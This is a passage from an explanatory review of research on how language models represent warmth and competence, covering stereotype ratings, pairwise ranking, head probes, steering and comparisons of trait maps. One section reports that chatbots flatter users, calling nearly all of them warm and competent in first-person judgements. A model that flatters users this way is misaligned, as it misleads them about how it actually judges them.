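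*Social-Group-Agnostic Word Embedding Debiasing via the Stereotype Content Model* (2022) used the same theory to reduce bias in embeddings. It described the theory's two dimensions as orthogonal, but they are often correlated in human ratings. Finding directions for these dimensions also doesn't show that they are important to how a model works, because almost any two sets of opposite words define a direction.

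Chatbots let researchers give a model the same questionnaire as a person. In *STEREOMAP*, Jeoung, Ge and Diesner (2023) asked two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Google's Bard to rate how American society views nearly 100 groups. GPT-3.5 and Bard rated a cluster that included rich people, Asian people and Jewish people higher for competence than for warmth. GPT-3.5's ratings for the cluster averaged 3.86 for competence and 3.08 for warmth on a five-point scale. All three models rated elderly people higher for warmth than for competence.

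The emotion ratings matched the theory less closely. All three models gave the highest contempt ratings to groups low on both dimensions, as predicted, but they also gave these groups the highest pity ratings, which the theory predicts for groups that seem warm but less competent. The students' ratings in the 2002 study by Fiske and colleagues departed from the theory in a similar way.

In *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, Ostrow and Lopez (2025) asked 97 participants and three models to rate the warmth and competence of seven groups: women, men, nonbinary people, gay men, lesbians, bisexual people and heterosexual people. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 arranged the groups much as the participants did, with women highest in warmth and men highest in competence, but in Gemini 1.5 Flash's ratings competence fell almost steadily as warmth rose. The models' averages were all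 between 3 and 4, while the human averages ranged from 2 to 4. Seven groups are too few to show much about the overall pattern of a model's ratings, but the study confirms that a model can order groups as people do while rating them more favourably.

### Ranking groups by comparison

Direct ratings tend to bunch together. When researchers at Fudan University applied StereoMap's method, more than a third of the groups received the same warmth score. *SCoUT* (Wu, Li and Xue, 2026) therefore had models compare 98 groups in pairs, among them doctors, criminals and poor white people. For each pair, a model chose the warmer group and, in a separate question, the more competent one. Wu and colleagues asked ten times per pair and covered both orders because models sometimes favour whichever option comes first.

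They turned these choices into scores with a method that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone published in 1927. It assumes that each group has an average score u, but that the impression it makes varies from one occasion to the next with a spread σ. The probability of choosing group i over group j is then

P(i over j) = Φ( (uᵢ − uⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²) )

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Suppose nurses have a warmth score of 1.0 and bankers a score of 0, each with a spread of 0.7. The combined spread is √(0.49 + 0.49) ≈ 0.99, so the value in the brackets is about 1.01. Φ(1.01) is about 0.84, which means that the model should choose nurses 84% of the time. If both spreads were 1.4, the same difference in scores would give only 69%.

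The method can also predict the results of comparisons that nobody has made. If a third group, criminals, has a score of −1.0 and the same spread of 0.7, the model should choose bankers over criminals 84% of the time and nurses over criminals 98% of the time. Fitting finds the scores and spreads that make the observed choices most probable. Wu and colleagues took the approach from *Utility Engineering* (2025), which applied it to models' preferences among outcomes and found that larger models had more consistent preferences, with fewer cycles in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

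Wu and colleagues tested their scores by using them to predict which group a model would choose more often in pairs they had set aside. For Llama 3.1 70B, the predictions were right for 95.4% of competence pairs and 95.8% of warmth pairs. For the smallest DeepSeek model, they were right for only 74.7% and 68.8%, but telling the model to reason before answering raised these to 87.8% and 84.4%. With that instruction, five models' rankings of the groups also matched closely, with average rank correlations of 0.97 for competence and 0.92 for warmth.

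High accuracy means that a model's choices fit a single ranking, but it doesn't show what the ranking is based on. A model that always chose the group whose name came first in the alphabet would also score very well. The agreement between models makes such an arbitrary rule unlikely, but they learned from overlapping text, so their rankings could all reflect how well liked a group is rather than how warm it is thought to be.

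Forced choices can also make a small difference look large. A model that would rate both nurses and teachers at 4 out of 5 might still choose nurses every time, and the formula would then place the two groups far apart. A large difference between two scores means the model chooses consistently, not necessarily that it would rate one group as much warmer. Wu and colleagues point out that their scores are more spread out than direct ratings, but they rescaled the scores on each dimension to a standard deviation of 1, which guarantees part of that result. The rescaling also makes it impossible to tell which of the two dimensions distinguishes the groups more.

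To test whether the ratings were meaningful, Wu and colleagues plotted the 98 groups by warmth and competence and used a program to divide them into four clusters. They then asked the model how much of each emotion the groups evoke.

| Cluster | Examples | Emotion that peaked there | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and competent | Doctors, teachers | Admiration | 3.58 |
| Competent but not warm | CEOs, lawyers | Envy | 2.52 |
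| Warm but not competent | Housekeepers, southerners | Pity | 3.26 |
| Neither | Criminals, goths | Contempt | 2.62 |

Each emotion was strongest where the stereotype content model predicts. The four clusters are weaker evidence, because a program set to find four clusters will find them even in evenly spread points. The language model's training data may also have included descriptions of the theory. Most of the groups come from well-known papers by Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues, and textbooks often reproduce the resulting map. A language model that had memorized the map could reproduce its corners without having learned similar judgements from ordinary text. Testing groups that the psychological literature has never rated would help separate the two explanations.

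Like Fiske and colleagues in 2002, Wu and colleagues asked only about warmth and competence, so they could not have found a third dimension. Beliefs are a plausible third dimension because they made up a larger share of ChatGPT's associations than of people's. Researchers could look for one by giving a model pairs of groups and having it judge how similar the groups in each pair are, as Koch and colleagues did with people.

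Asking about warmth and competence separately at least allows the two ratings to differ. In *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (2026), they correlated negatively in all six models, with correlations between −0.56 and −0.16. If the models had rated both on a single scale from good to bad, the correlations would have been positive.

### Probing attention heads for the rankings

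Wu and colleagues next looked for the scores inside Llama 3.3 70B. Each layer contains attention heads, components that gather information from other tokens and output a short list of numbers. For each group, the researchers wrote a neutral prompt containing its name and a brief description of warmth or competence, and averaged each head's output over the prompt. They then trained a separate linear probe on each head to predict the group's score.

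The best head reached a rank correlation of 0.83 for warmth and 0.90 for competence, and the top 1% of heads averaged 0.73 and 0.79. Most of the successful heads were in the upper-middle layers. Wu and colleagues conclude that a small number of heads hold the information, and that the model therefore encodes these stereotypes internally as well as producing them in its answers.

The strength of this evidence depends on how the researchers tested the probes. Llama 3.3 70B has 5,120 heads, each of which outputs 128 numbers, and the best of thousands of probes will look better than it is by chance. If no head contained relevant information and each probe were tested on 98 groups it had not learned from, the correlations would scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.1, and the highest of the 5,120 would be a little under 0.4. Picking the best head therefore could not by itself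 produce correlations of 0.83 or 0.90.

The danger is much greater if the probes were scored on the same groups they learned from. A probe with 128 weights can fit any 98 scores exactly. Wu and colleagues used ridge regression, which penalises large weights to limit this problem. But even under the heaviest penalty, a probe scored on its own training groups would still reach a correlation of about 0.7 if the 128 numbers were independent noise. The numbers in a real head are not independent, so the correlation for a head without information would be lower, but nobody knows how much lower. Wu and colleagues describe setting aside pairs of groups to test the Thurstone scores. They do not describe setting aside any groups to test the head probes, so the 0.83 and 0.90 are hard to interpret.

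A second test provides better evidence because it used words from outside the probes' training data, which contained only group names. Wu and colleagues took words from *Computational Modeling of Stereotype Content in Text* that people had rated for warmth and competence, and put them into sentences of the form "The person is known as ... by others." For each dimension, the probes from the 20 best heads gave higher average scores to the 25 words people rated highest than to the 25 rated lowest.

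| Difference in average probe score | Warmth | Competence |
|---|---|---|
| Ten highest-scoring groups minus ten lowest | 0.087 | 0.125 |
| 25 highest-rated words minus 25 lowest | 0.081 | 0.038 |

The difference between words was almost as large as the difference between groups for warmth, but less than a third as large for competence. Wu and colleagues infer that the competence heads respond more to group identity, while the warmth heads respond more to the meaning of descriptive words. They suggest that this pattern comes from the training text. People infer competence largely from status, and texts often mention a profession or social class together with words about ability, so a model can learn to associate competence with the name of a group. Warmth depends more on the situation, so writers have to express it in words such as "kind" or "cold".

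If that is right, a user who mentions being a surgeon might shift a model's competence representation more than one who writes a clever message without mentioning a job. But the comparison between groups and words is not quite fair, because the probes were trained on the groups but not the words, and the two kinds of prompt differed in form. All four differences are also tiny compared with the scores the probes were meant to predict, which ranged from −2.53 to 2.17 for warmth. The probes put groups and words in roughly the right order but give little information about how far apart they are.

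Valence could also explain part of the asymmetry. Words for warmth and coldness tend to be strongly good or bad, so a probe that only distinguished liked groups from disliked ones would separate these words easily. Applying the warmth probe to competence words such as "skilled" and "incompetent" would test this. If it separated those just as well, it would be measuring something more general than warmth. Wu and colleagues tested each probe only on words for its own dimension.

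The prompt also described the dimension, so the model may have worked out the judgement because the prompt mentioned it. A person who hears "warmth" and "bankers" in one sentence will probably consider how warm bankers are, but might not have done so otherwise. The model may not make such a judgement when a user asks for help with a laptop, since that kind of request rarely mentions warmth.

### Steering the heads

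A probe can detect information that a model never uses, so Wu and colleagues also tested whether changing the activations changed what the model wrote. They shifted the output of the selected heads along the direction each probe had learned. In a story about a CEO who meets a stranger, steering warmth down made the CEO guarded, while steering it up made the CEO friendly and led the CEO to offer help. Steering competence changed an intern's research talk from hesitant to confident.

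In a larger test, the model wrote reviews of professors described by race and gender. A separate classifier scored how communal the language was, or how much it presented the professor as caring and cooperative. On average, the score fell by 17 points when the researchers steered warmth down and rose by 29 points when they steered it up.

| Professor | Steered down | No steering | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
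| White man | 36.43 | 61.25 | 90.83 |
| White woman | 42.36 | 62.29 | 91.88 |
| Black man | 43.33 | 63.33 | 76.77 |
| Black woman | 39.38 | 58.45 | 83.81 |
| Hispanic man | 57.02 | 49.38 | 86.43 |
| Hispanic woman | 30.89 | 56.31 | 81.76 |
| Asian man | 34.20 | 61.04 | 91.77 |
| Asian woman | 41.88 | 52.29 | 88.42 |
| Average | 40.44 | 57.54 | 86.71 |

The scores moved in the intended direction in 15 of the 16 cases. The exception was Hispanic men, whose reviews became almost 8 points more communal when the model was steered to make them less communal. The size of the effect also varied, with upward steering raising the score by 13 points for Black men and 37 for Hispanic men.

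Steering made the reviews warmer or colder overall, but it did not make the model treat the eight kinds of professor more alike, which matters to anyone who hopes to use it to correct stereotyped treatment. Without steering, the most and least communal reviews were 14 points apart. The gap was 15 points after steering up and 26 after steering down.

The experiment is better evidence that the heads affect the model's writing than that they represent warmth specifically. Communal language is only a proxy for warmth, and steering the model towards praise in general might also have raised the score. Three comparisons would help show whether the effect is specific to warmth: steering with random directions, scoring the same reviews for competence, and repeating the numerical test with the competence heads. Wu and colleagues report none of them. If steering towards warmth also made the professors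 sound more competent, either the effect spilled over from warmth to competence or the direction may actually represent valence.

### From a group's reputation to an individual

None of these experiments examined how a model represents the person it is talking to. StereoMap asked the models how others view each group and explicitly told them not to give their personal beliefs. A model might correctly report that Americans regard housekeepers as less competent and still give a housekeeper the same help as a lawyer.

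Some evidence suggests that the distinction between knowing an association and applying it matters less for models than for people. In the 2025 study by Nicolas and Caliskan, asking for a model's own associations produced largely the same dimensions as asking for society's. The associations also predicted the content of stories the models wrote about the groups, so they affect more than questionnaire answers. But this result may not extend to a nurse who asks for help with a spreadsheet, because that request doesn't name the group or invite the model to use what it knows about nurses, as a request for a story about a nurse does.

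Research on models' preferences gives reason for caution about scores like SCoUT's. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted Thurstone's model to choices between outcomes, and the fitted scores predicted more than 85% of held-out choices in all 28 cases. The study then told models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition, and compared the work they produced for outcomes they ranked high and low. The preferences did not act as incentives. Scores that predict one kind of forced choice well may therefore be a poor guide to what a model does in a different task.

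For a group stereotype to affect a user, the model would have to infer the user's group, apply the stereotype to that person, and give it enough weight against everything else in the conversation to change the answer. This weight matters because individuals differ far more than stereotypes suggest. In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), the words that came to people's minds depended little on their social group. When people predicted how members of a group would respond, they exaggerated the differences somewhat, and language models exaggerated them much more. A model that relied on such an exaggerated picture of Republicans or Democrats would often be wrong about an individual user.

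## Comparing a model's map of personality traits with the human one

Researchers can start with hundreds of traits, measure how closely the model relates each pair, and compare the result with how people relate the same pairs. If warmth and competence are the main dimensions, they should emerge without researchers asking about them. This method could also reveal a third dimension, unlike asking the model only how warm and how competent a group is.

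### How to compare two arrangements of traits

Suppose people have rated many characters for how kind, honest, clever and hard-working they are. If characters with high ratings for kindness also tend to have high ratings for honesty, the two traits correlate. On the model's side, a researcher finds a direction in the activations for each trait and calculates how similar the directions are. Invented results for the six possible pairs might look like this:

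| Pair of traits | Human ratings | Model's directions |
|---|---|---|
| Kind, honest | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Kind, clever | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Kind, hard-working | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Honest, clever | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Honest, hard-working | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Clever, hard-working | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The Mantel correlation, which Nathan Mantel introduced in 1967 for studying clusters of disease, is the ordinary correlation between the two columns. The human column averages 0.35 and the model's column 0.25. For each pair, the researcher multiplies the two differences from these averages, and the six products add up to 0.235. The squared differences add up to 0.335 for people and 0.215 for the model. The correlation is therefore

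0.235 / √(0.335 × 0.215) ≈ 0.88

The usual significance test assumes that the entries are independent, but each trait appears in several pairs, so a bad direction for "honest" would distort three of the six entries. Researchers therefore use a permutation test, in which they shuffle the trait labels on the model's side, recalculate the correlation, and count how often the result is at least as high as the real correlation. Swapping "kind" and "clever", for example, lowers the correlation to −0.32. There are 24 ways to order four labels and only the correct one reaches 0.88, which gives a p-value of 1/24, or about 0.04.

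One wrong order of the traits gives nearly as high a correlation as the correct one. Swapping "kind" with "clever" and "honest" with "hard-working" still gives 0.80, because each table consists mainly of two close pairs, and these still line up. A high Mantel correlation therefore shows that two arrangements have a similar shape, but researchers have to look at the traits along each dimension to learn what it means.

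### Fictional characters in human ratings and in Qwen

Geng and colleagues made this comparison with 385 trait scales and Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. The human ratings came from an online quiz in which volunteers rate fictional characters from 1 to 100 between two opposites, such as "cowardly" and "brave". About 3.4 million raters had given 77 million ratings, and the analysis used 2,000 of the characters. When Geng and colleagues randomly split the raters in half, the trait tables from the two halves correlated at 0.998. Noise in the human ratings therefore explains almost none of the difference between people and the model.

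To find the model's direction for a trait, the researchers had it act out both ends of the scale. For the cunning end of one scale, they told it that it was Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones* and known for being cunning. They then asked it what it would do in ten scenarios that did not name the trait. Using five characters for each end and collecting three answers per scenario gave them 150 answers for each end. A second language model scored how strongly each answer expressed the trait, and the researchers kept only the clear cases. They averaged the layer 20 activations over the remaining answers for each end and took the difference between the two averages as the trait's direction.

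The 385 scales form 73,920 pairs, and the Mantel correlation between the two tables was 0.77. With shuffled labels, the correlations centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.004. The size of the correlation is more informative than this comparison, which shows only that the tables are related, as we would expect for a model that can use the words correctly.

Synonyms could have inflated this correlation, since any model that treats "kind" and "nice" alike will match people on that pair. Geng and colleagues therefore grouped scales that correlated at 0.8 or more in the human ratings and removed all pairs within a group. Across the remaining 79% of pairs, the model and the human ratings still correlated at 0.71. Most traits also matched individually, with a median correlation of 0.80 between a trait's relations to all the others in the model and those in the human ratings.

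The first principal component of the model's directions accounted for 37% of their variation. It separated knowledgeable from ignorant, diligent from lazy and precise from vague, and Geng and colleagues call it intellectual competence. The second accounted for 22% and separated warm from cold, friendly from unfriendly and kind from cruel, so they call it social warmth. No other component reached 10%. Geng and colleagues identify the first two components with the intellectual and social axes that Rosenberg and colleagues found in 1968.

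These names fit only roughly. The competence component also separated factual from exaggerating and ironic from profound, which describe how someone talks more than what they can do. The warmth component also separated joyful from miserable and sunny from gloomy, so it may partly represent pleasantness. Still, Qwen has two large components, while a model that distinguished only good from bad would have one. The agreement with people also doesn't depend on competence alone, since the Mantel correlation was still 0.61 after Geng and colleagues removed the first component from every direction.

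The Mantel correlation depends mostly on agreement about the largest components, because a component's influence on the similarity table grows with the square of its share of the variation. According to the published figures, the first two components account for 59% of the variation but about 94% of the total squared similarity in the model's table. A model's map could therefore lack finer distinctions, such as the one between honesty and friendliness, and still correlate highly with the human map.

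### The effect of naming characters

Geng and colleagues used character names because the model often would not act out a bad trait on its own. They tried three kinds of prompt on 402 scales and compared the results on the 220 that worked with all three.

| What the prompt named | Scales with enough clear answers | Mantel correlation on the 220 shared scales |
|---|---|---|
| The trait only | 255 | 0.64 |
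| The character only | 310 | 0.71 |
| Both | 385 | 0.78 |

With only the trait named, 18 of 54 morally loaded scales lacked enough clear answers at the harmful end. With both named, none did.

However, some of the human data entered the model's table through the choice of names. For each end of a scale, the researchers chose the five characters with the most extreme human ratings. A character whom people rate as very kind and very honest could serve as an example for both scales. The model would then produce similar activations for kindness and honesty because it was playing the same character, even if it did not otherwise link the two traits. Such overlap must have been common, because 877 characters filled up to 3,850 places.

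The correlation of 0.64 from prompts without names avoids this problem, so it is the safer estimate of how well the model's own arrangement matches the human one. It may be somewhat too low, because directions are noisier when a model acts out traits less clearly. The directions in the main experiment do seem to capture traits and not just particular characters. Directions for the same trait from different pairs of characters had a median correlation of 0.60, compared with a median near zero for randomly chosen different traits.

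### Reading characters from their dialogue

Geng and colleagues also tested the directions on quotations from 256 characters they had not used to find those directions. Each character's quotations totaled at least 300 words and contained almost no trait words. To get a profile of each character, they averaged the model's activations over the character's lines and measured how well this average matched each of the 385 directions. The median correlation between a character's profile and the human ratings of that character was 0.33, and the correlation was positive for 95% of the characters. On the 195 scales where people and the model had agreed best, the median was 0.40.

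Geng and colleagues conclude from the failures that the directions pick up how a character talks, which in fiction can differ from who the character is. People rate Little John, Robin Hood's companion, as warm, but his blunt lines gave him a cold and self-interested profile. Aladdin's clever talk made him look studious and disciplined, although people see him as a spontaneous goof-off. Denny Crane, an ageing lawyer in *Boston Legal*, speaks confidently and came out as focused and precise, but people rate him as absent-minded.

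These mistakes also make it less likely that the model simply recognised famous lines and recalled each character's reputation. They suggest that a chatbot, which usually has only a user's writing as evidence, might represent a blunt but kind person as cold.

The median may overstate how well the profiles capture individual characters. Many characters in popular stories are determined and clever, so a generic profile that described everyone this way would correlate with most of the human ratings. The permutation test doesn't rule this out, because shuffling the traits would destroy the match even for a generic profile. Two of the three failures fit this explanation, because Aladdin and Denny Crane both came out as more disciplined or focused than people think they are. Comparing each profile with the ratings of a different character would show how much of the match is specific to the individual.

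### Whether the dimensions belong to people or to words

Geng and colleagues suggest that language contains the structure of human impressions and that any capable learner would pick it up from text. But if so, the structure may not be specific to people. The model may have arranged the traits according to a more general pattern in what words mean.

The best-known account of that pattern comes from the psychologist Charles Osgood and colleagues, who in the 1950s asked people to rate all kinds of words on scales such as soft–hard and ugly–beautiful. Scales that seem unrelated turned out to go together. Three dimensions summarised most of the ratings:

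- evaluation, from bad to good;
- potency, from weak to strong;
- activity, from passive to active.

In this scheme, a tornado is bad, strong and active, while a pillow is good, weak and passive. Later studies found similar dimensions in many countries. Warmth and competence could be evaluation and potency applied to people.

Dodds, Alshaabi and colleagues (2021), in *Ousiometrics*, revised this scheme using ratings of about 20,000 English words and phrases. They found that two dimensions, goodness and aggression, accounted for 91% of the variation. They prefer to describe the same plane with axes rotated by 45 degrees, which they call power and danger:

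power = (goodness + aggression) / √2

danger = (aggression − goodness) / √2

"Success" scores 0.76 for power and −0.05 for danger, while "murderer" scores 0.08 for power and 0.68 for danger. Although one word is positive and the other negative, their directions are almost at right angles rather than opposite. Similarly, an incompetent person and a cruel person are both bad, but in different ways.

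Dodds and colleagues then analysed ratings of 2,000 fictional characters from the quiz that Geng and colleagues used. The first dimension ran from lazy and incompetent to diligent and competent, and the second from nice and kind to naughty and cruel. They match these dimensions with power and danger. Their result strengthens the comparison with Qwen, because people's ratings also put competence first and warmth second. But it suggests that the dimension separating cruel people from kind ones may also separate an earthquake from a calm sea.

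The human ratings vary along more than these two dimensions. *Archetypometrics*, by Dodds, Zimmerman and colleagues, describes six, including one from traditionalist to adventurer and another from brute to geek. Together the six account for 74.6% of the variation, according to *Archetypometrics of 'Friends'* (2026).

In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) looked for Osgood's dimensions inside language models. They used the embedding matrix, which holds the numbers that represent each token before the first layer processes it. They found a direction for kind–cruel, for example, by averaging the differences within ten pairs of words with opposite meanings. They placed 301 words on 28 such directions and compared the results with ratings by 1,750 Americans.

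The words' positions correlated with the human ratings at 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale. The relations between scales matched the human ones better. For Google's Gemma 3 12B, the table of correlations between scales matched the human table at 0.82. A table of similarities between the directions themselves, which does not depend on which 301 words were chosen, matched at 0.76.

In the models Kozlowski and colleagues studied, three components accounted for 40 to 55% of the variation across 28 scales, compared with about 11% if the scales had been unrelated. The human ratings reproduced evaluation (good–bad), potency and activity. In the Gemma models, the first component was also good–bad, and the third roughly matched activity. But the second, which they call vibrancy, ran from blank to colourful and from bland to savoury, with "plain" and "slow" at one end and "spicy" and "charming" at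 the other.

These results show that a model can match human ratings about as closely as in Geng and colleagues' experiment without representing anyone's personality. A word's embedding is the same in every sentence, and many of the 301 words, such as "winter" and "box", do not refer to people. A high Mantel correlation for personality traits is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned something specific about how people judge one another.

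Two findings are evidence against explaining the results by general word meaning alone. First, prompts that named only a character, with no trait words, produced directions that matched the human ratings at 0.71, although the shared characters may have contributed to the match. Second, the largest components of general meaning in Gemma were goodness and vibrancy, whereas the largest component of Qwen's trait directions was competence. This contrast is only suggestive because the two studies used different scales and different parts of different models.

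Warmth is harder than competence to separate from general favourability. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), the direction for agreeableness, the standard personality trait closest to warmth, had cosine similarities of 0.25 to 0.37 with those for conscientiousness, extraversion and openness, and −0.55 with that for neuroticism. People mostly consider the first three traits desirable and neuroticism undesirable. Favourability would produce this pattern, but people's ratings of these traits also tend to correlate in the same way.

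A direct test would be to apply the trait directions to things that have no intentions. If a model's kind–cruel direction separated gentle weather from violent storms as well as it separated kind people from cruel ones, it would be measuring something broader than warmth. Researchers could also find a safe–dangerous direction from descriptions of objects and weather, remove it from the trait directions, and check whether kindness and honesty still lay close together. If they did, the model would have a dimension of warmth that a general distinction between good and bad could not explain. Sayans-Jiménez and colleagues similarly separated the overall evaluation of a group from judgements of its morality or competence in human ratings.

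### How the choice of items decides the components

Principal components depend on which items the researcher includes. Suppose a model has two independent dimensions, warmth and competence, and every trait lies entirely on one of them. With 30 competence traits and 20 warmth traits of equal strength, competence comes first and accounts for 30/50, or 60%, of the variation. If the researcher adds 25 warmth traits, warmth comes first with 45/75, also 60%, even though the model has not changed. The shares of 37% and 22% in Qwen therefore do not show that competence matters more in the model than warmth, because the quiz may contain more scales about competence.

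The results also depend on which scales the researchers left out. Geng and colleagues excluded scales about age, gender, nationality, appearance, occupation, social class, religion and political party to focus on personality. Kozlowski and colleagues dropped liberal–conservative because the human ratings varied too much. Neither study could therefore give much weight to political beliefs, a dimension Koch and colleagues found for social groups, or to femininity and youth, which others found for faces. Two related scales remained in the study of Qwen, activist–nonpartisan and androgynous–gendered. They matched the human ratings worst of all 385 scales, with correlations of −0.14 and −0.04. Geng and colleagues attribute such poor matches to vague scales on which most characters score near the middle.

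The first component is very different when the items are roles that a model plays. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models play 275 roles, from consultants and teachers to ghosts and swarms. Each model answered 240 questions in each role under five instructions. For each role, the researchers averaged the activations separately over answers in which the model took on the role completely and answers in which it still identified itself as an AI, so a role could yield two vectors. They then calculated the principal components of these vectors, of which each model had 377 to 463.

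In all three models, the first component ran from fantastical or dramatic roles, such as bard and ghost, to roles such as reviewer and consultant. The models' default behaviour lay almost at the consultant end of this component, but well away from both ends of the other leading components. Lu and colleagues conclude that the first component measures how much a role resembles the helpful assistant that developers train a chatbot to be, and they call the corresponding direction the Assistant Axis. The roles' positions on this component had a correlation above 0.92 between any two models.

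Only some of the components resembled warmth. In Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, the third component ran from caregivers and counsellors to hackers and spies, and Lu and colleagues tentatively label it empathetic to blunt. In Llama 3.3 70B, the third component seemed to run from passionate to robotic. In both models, the second component separated collective beings such as hives from individuals such as teenagers, possibly because many of the roles were not human.

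Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 traits instead of roles, which is closer to what Geng and colleagues did. The first two components were still not warmth and competence.

| Items | Models | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 385 trait scales (Geng and colleagues) | Qwen 2.5 7B | Intellectual competence | Social warmth |
| 240 traits (Lu and colleagues) | Gemma 2 27B | Calm to reactive | Understated to expansive |
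| 240 traits (Lu and colleagues) | Qwen 3 32B | Calm to reactive | Analytical to intuitive |
| 240 traits (Lu and colleagues) | Llama 3.3 70B | Agreeable to antagonistic | Analytical to intuitive |
| 275 roles (Lu and colleagues) | All three | Likeness to the default assistant | Collective to individual (Qwen, Llama); informal to systematic (Gemma) |
| 301 general words (Kozlowski and colleagues) | Gemma 3 | Good to bad | Vibrancy |

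The results for traits may be easier to reconcile than they look, because Llama's first and third components somewhat resemble the two that human ratings produce when warmth and competence are correlated, which are the sum of the two and the contrast between them. The favourable end of Llama's first component included "supportive" and "diplomatic", which are warm, but also "conscientious" and "strategic", which are closer to competent. The third component in both Llama and Qwen contrasted approachable traits, such as "empathetic" and "forgiving", with "specialized" and "erudite". Llama's second component contrasted analytical and intuitive styles.

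The competence component in the study by Geng and colleagues might partly be the Assistant Axis. Its favourable end was precise, factual and diligent, which is also how a chatbot normally writes. If the two directions were nearly the same, the model would have been separating answers that resembled its usual writing from those that did not, and the match with human judgements of competence would partly be a coincidence resulting from how developers train assistants. Calculating both directions in one model would settle this.

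The axis probably existed in some form before the models were trained as assistants. Lu and colleagues ran the base version of Gemma 2 27B, one of the three models, on the role-playing answers that the chatbot version had written, and found nearly the same components. The base model had apparently learned from ordinary text to distinguish careful, professional speech from theatrical speech.

Even a large component of the role vectors accounts for only part of what a model computes. Lu and colleagues found that the components of their role space together explained between 19% and 34% of the variation in activations on ordinary chat answers, and they suggest that much of the rest concerns the answer's content and grammar. Beckmann and Butlin also point out in *Where is the Mind?* (2026) that the evidence for this role space comes from a single study of 275 roles in fairly small models.

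### From roles to users

All of these trait and role directions came from a model speaking as a character, so the model may use different directions to encode a user's traits. Geng and colleagues came closer to a chatbot's conversation with a user when they used their directions to read dialogue, but they presented the lines as plain text, so the model was not talking to the characters.

In a small experiment, Beckmann and Butlin gave Qwen 3 32B a conversation in which a user gradually leads the model to describe itself as conscious, which moves it away from the assistant end of the Assistant Axis. In one version, they held the activations near the assistant end whenever the model was writing. This kept the model close to its usual self during its own turns but hardly changed its position on the axis while it processed the user's messages. They suggest that during those messages the axis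 represents the user instead of the assistant.

If that is right, a direction found in role-play could also help researchers read a model's impression of a user. But the experiment used only one conversation, and the activations during the user's turns may have reflected the topic or style of the messages rather than anything about their writer. Researchers could test this by keeping a message the same and changing only what the model has learned earlier about its writer.

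## Reading warmth and competence judgements of the user from activations

The misspelt request for help with a laptop comes from the most direct test so far of whether models represent their users' warmth and competence. Deas and McKeown looked for both dimensions in the activations of three small chatbots as each processed a single message. The chatbots, Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, have about 1 to 8 billion parameters.

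### Asking the model for its impression

Deas and McKeown first asked models directly for judgements of warmth and competence. Each model wrote messages to fit particular traits, such as "friendly and lazy", and later received the same messages as input. In a first-person version, the user sent the message and then asked for the model's impression of "me". In a third-person version, the user asked about the author of a text. The model had to choose between "warm" and "cold", or between "competent" and "incompetent", and an answer was correct if it matched the trait the message was written to fit.

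| Model | Warmth of "me" | Warmth of the author | Competence of "me" | Competence of the author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 47.7% | 61.5% | 51.8% | 59.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.7% | 80.8% | 51.9% | 65.1% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 47.7% | 74.0% | 56.7% | 61.3% |

The first-person answers were close to chance because the models nearly always chose the favourable word. Llama 3.1 8B called 96% of users warm and 98% competent. When the question was about the author of a text, those figures fell to 53% and 58%. About 52% of the messages came from the favourable end of a competence trait, so a model that called everyone competent would score 52%, and both Llama models scored almost exactly that. Their first-person answers are therefore almost no evidence of whether they distinguish one user from another.

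Deas and McKeown suspect that chatbot training causes the flattery, but their results for base models are mixed. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B labelled only 48% of users and 7% of authors warm, which supports the idea. But it labelled over 99% of both groups competent, and the other two base models gave the favourable answer at least about 92% of the time on every question. The prompts always listed the favourable word first, so the base models may have repeated the first option. The order of the options can't explain why the chatbots answered differently about "me" and about an author, because it was the same in both versions of the prompt.

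A model that always answers "warm" might still give that word a higher probability after a friendly message than after a hostile one. Unlike a probe, a forced choice between two words doesn't learn where to draw the line between warm and cold. Comparing the probability of "warm" across messages would be a fairer test of what can be learned by asking the model, and it would not require access to activations.

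### Messages written to fit a trait

To train the probes, Deas and McKeown took 131 warmth adjectives and 104 competence adjectives from dictionaries that psychologists had compiled for research on stereotypes. The warmth words covered sociability and morality, such as "hospitable" and "unkind". The competence words covered ability and agency, such as "brilliant" and "helpless". Each model wrote ten messages for every single trait and ten for every pair of a warmth trait and a competence trait, in both orders. That makes

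10 × (2 × 131 × 104 + 131 + 104) = 274,830 messages per model

Llama 3.1 8B was instructed to write a sample message that a user with given traits might send to a helpful chatbot. For "understanding" and "motivated", it wrote a polite request for help with a first budget. For "vicious" and "lethargic", it wrote a complaint that the chatbot would only offer "generic nonsense".

Some messages fit their labels poorly. Given "unperceptive" and "supportive", OLMo wrote a bare request for help that shows neither trait. Given "fake" and "creative", Llama 3.1 8B invented a "renowned temporal archaeologist" who needs help with a portal in the laboratory. The message is playful, but it was labelled cold because "fake" is an unfavourable moral trait.

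Four researchers in language technology therefore checked a sample of 81 pairs of messages for each dimension and model. The two messages in a pair differed in only one dimension, and the researchers chose the warmer or more competent one. Cohen's kappa between their choices and the intended traits was 0.75 for warmth and 0.60 for competence, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. With two equally likely answers, this means their choices matched the intended trait in about 88% and 80% of the pairs. Most of the messages conveyed the intended trait to human readers, although comparing two messages is easier than judging one alone.

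### Accuracy by layer and dimension

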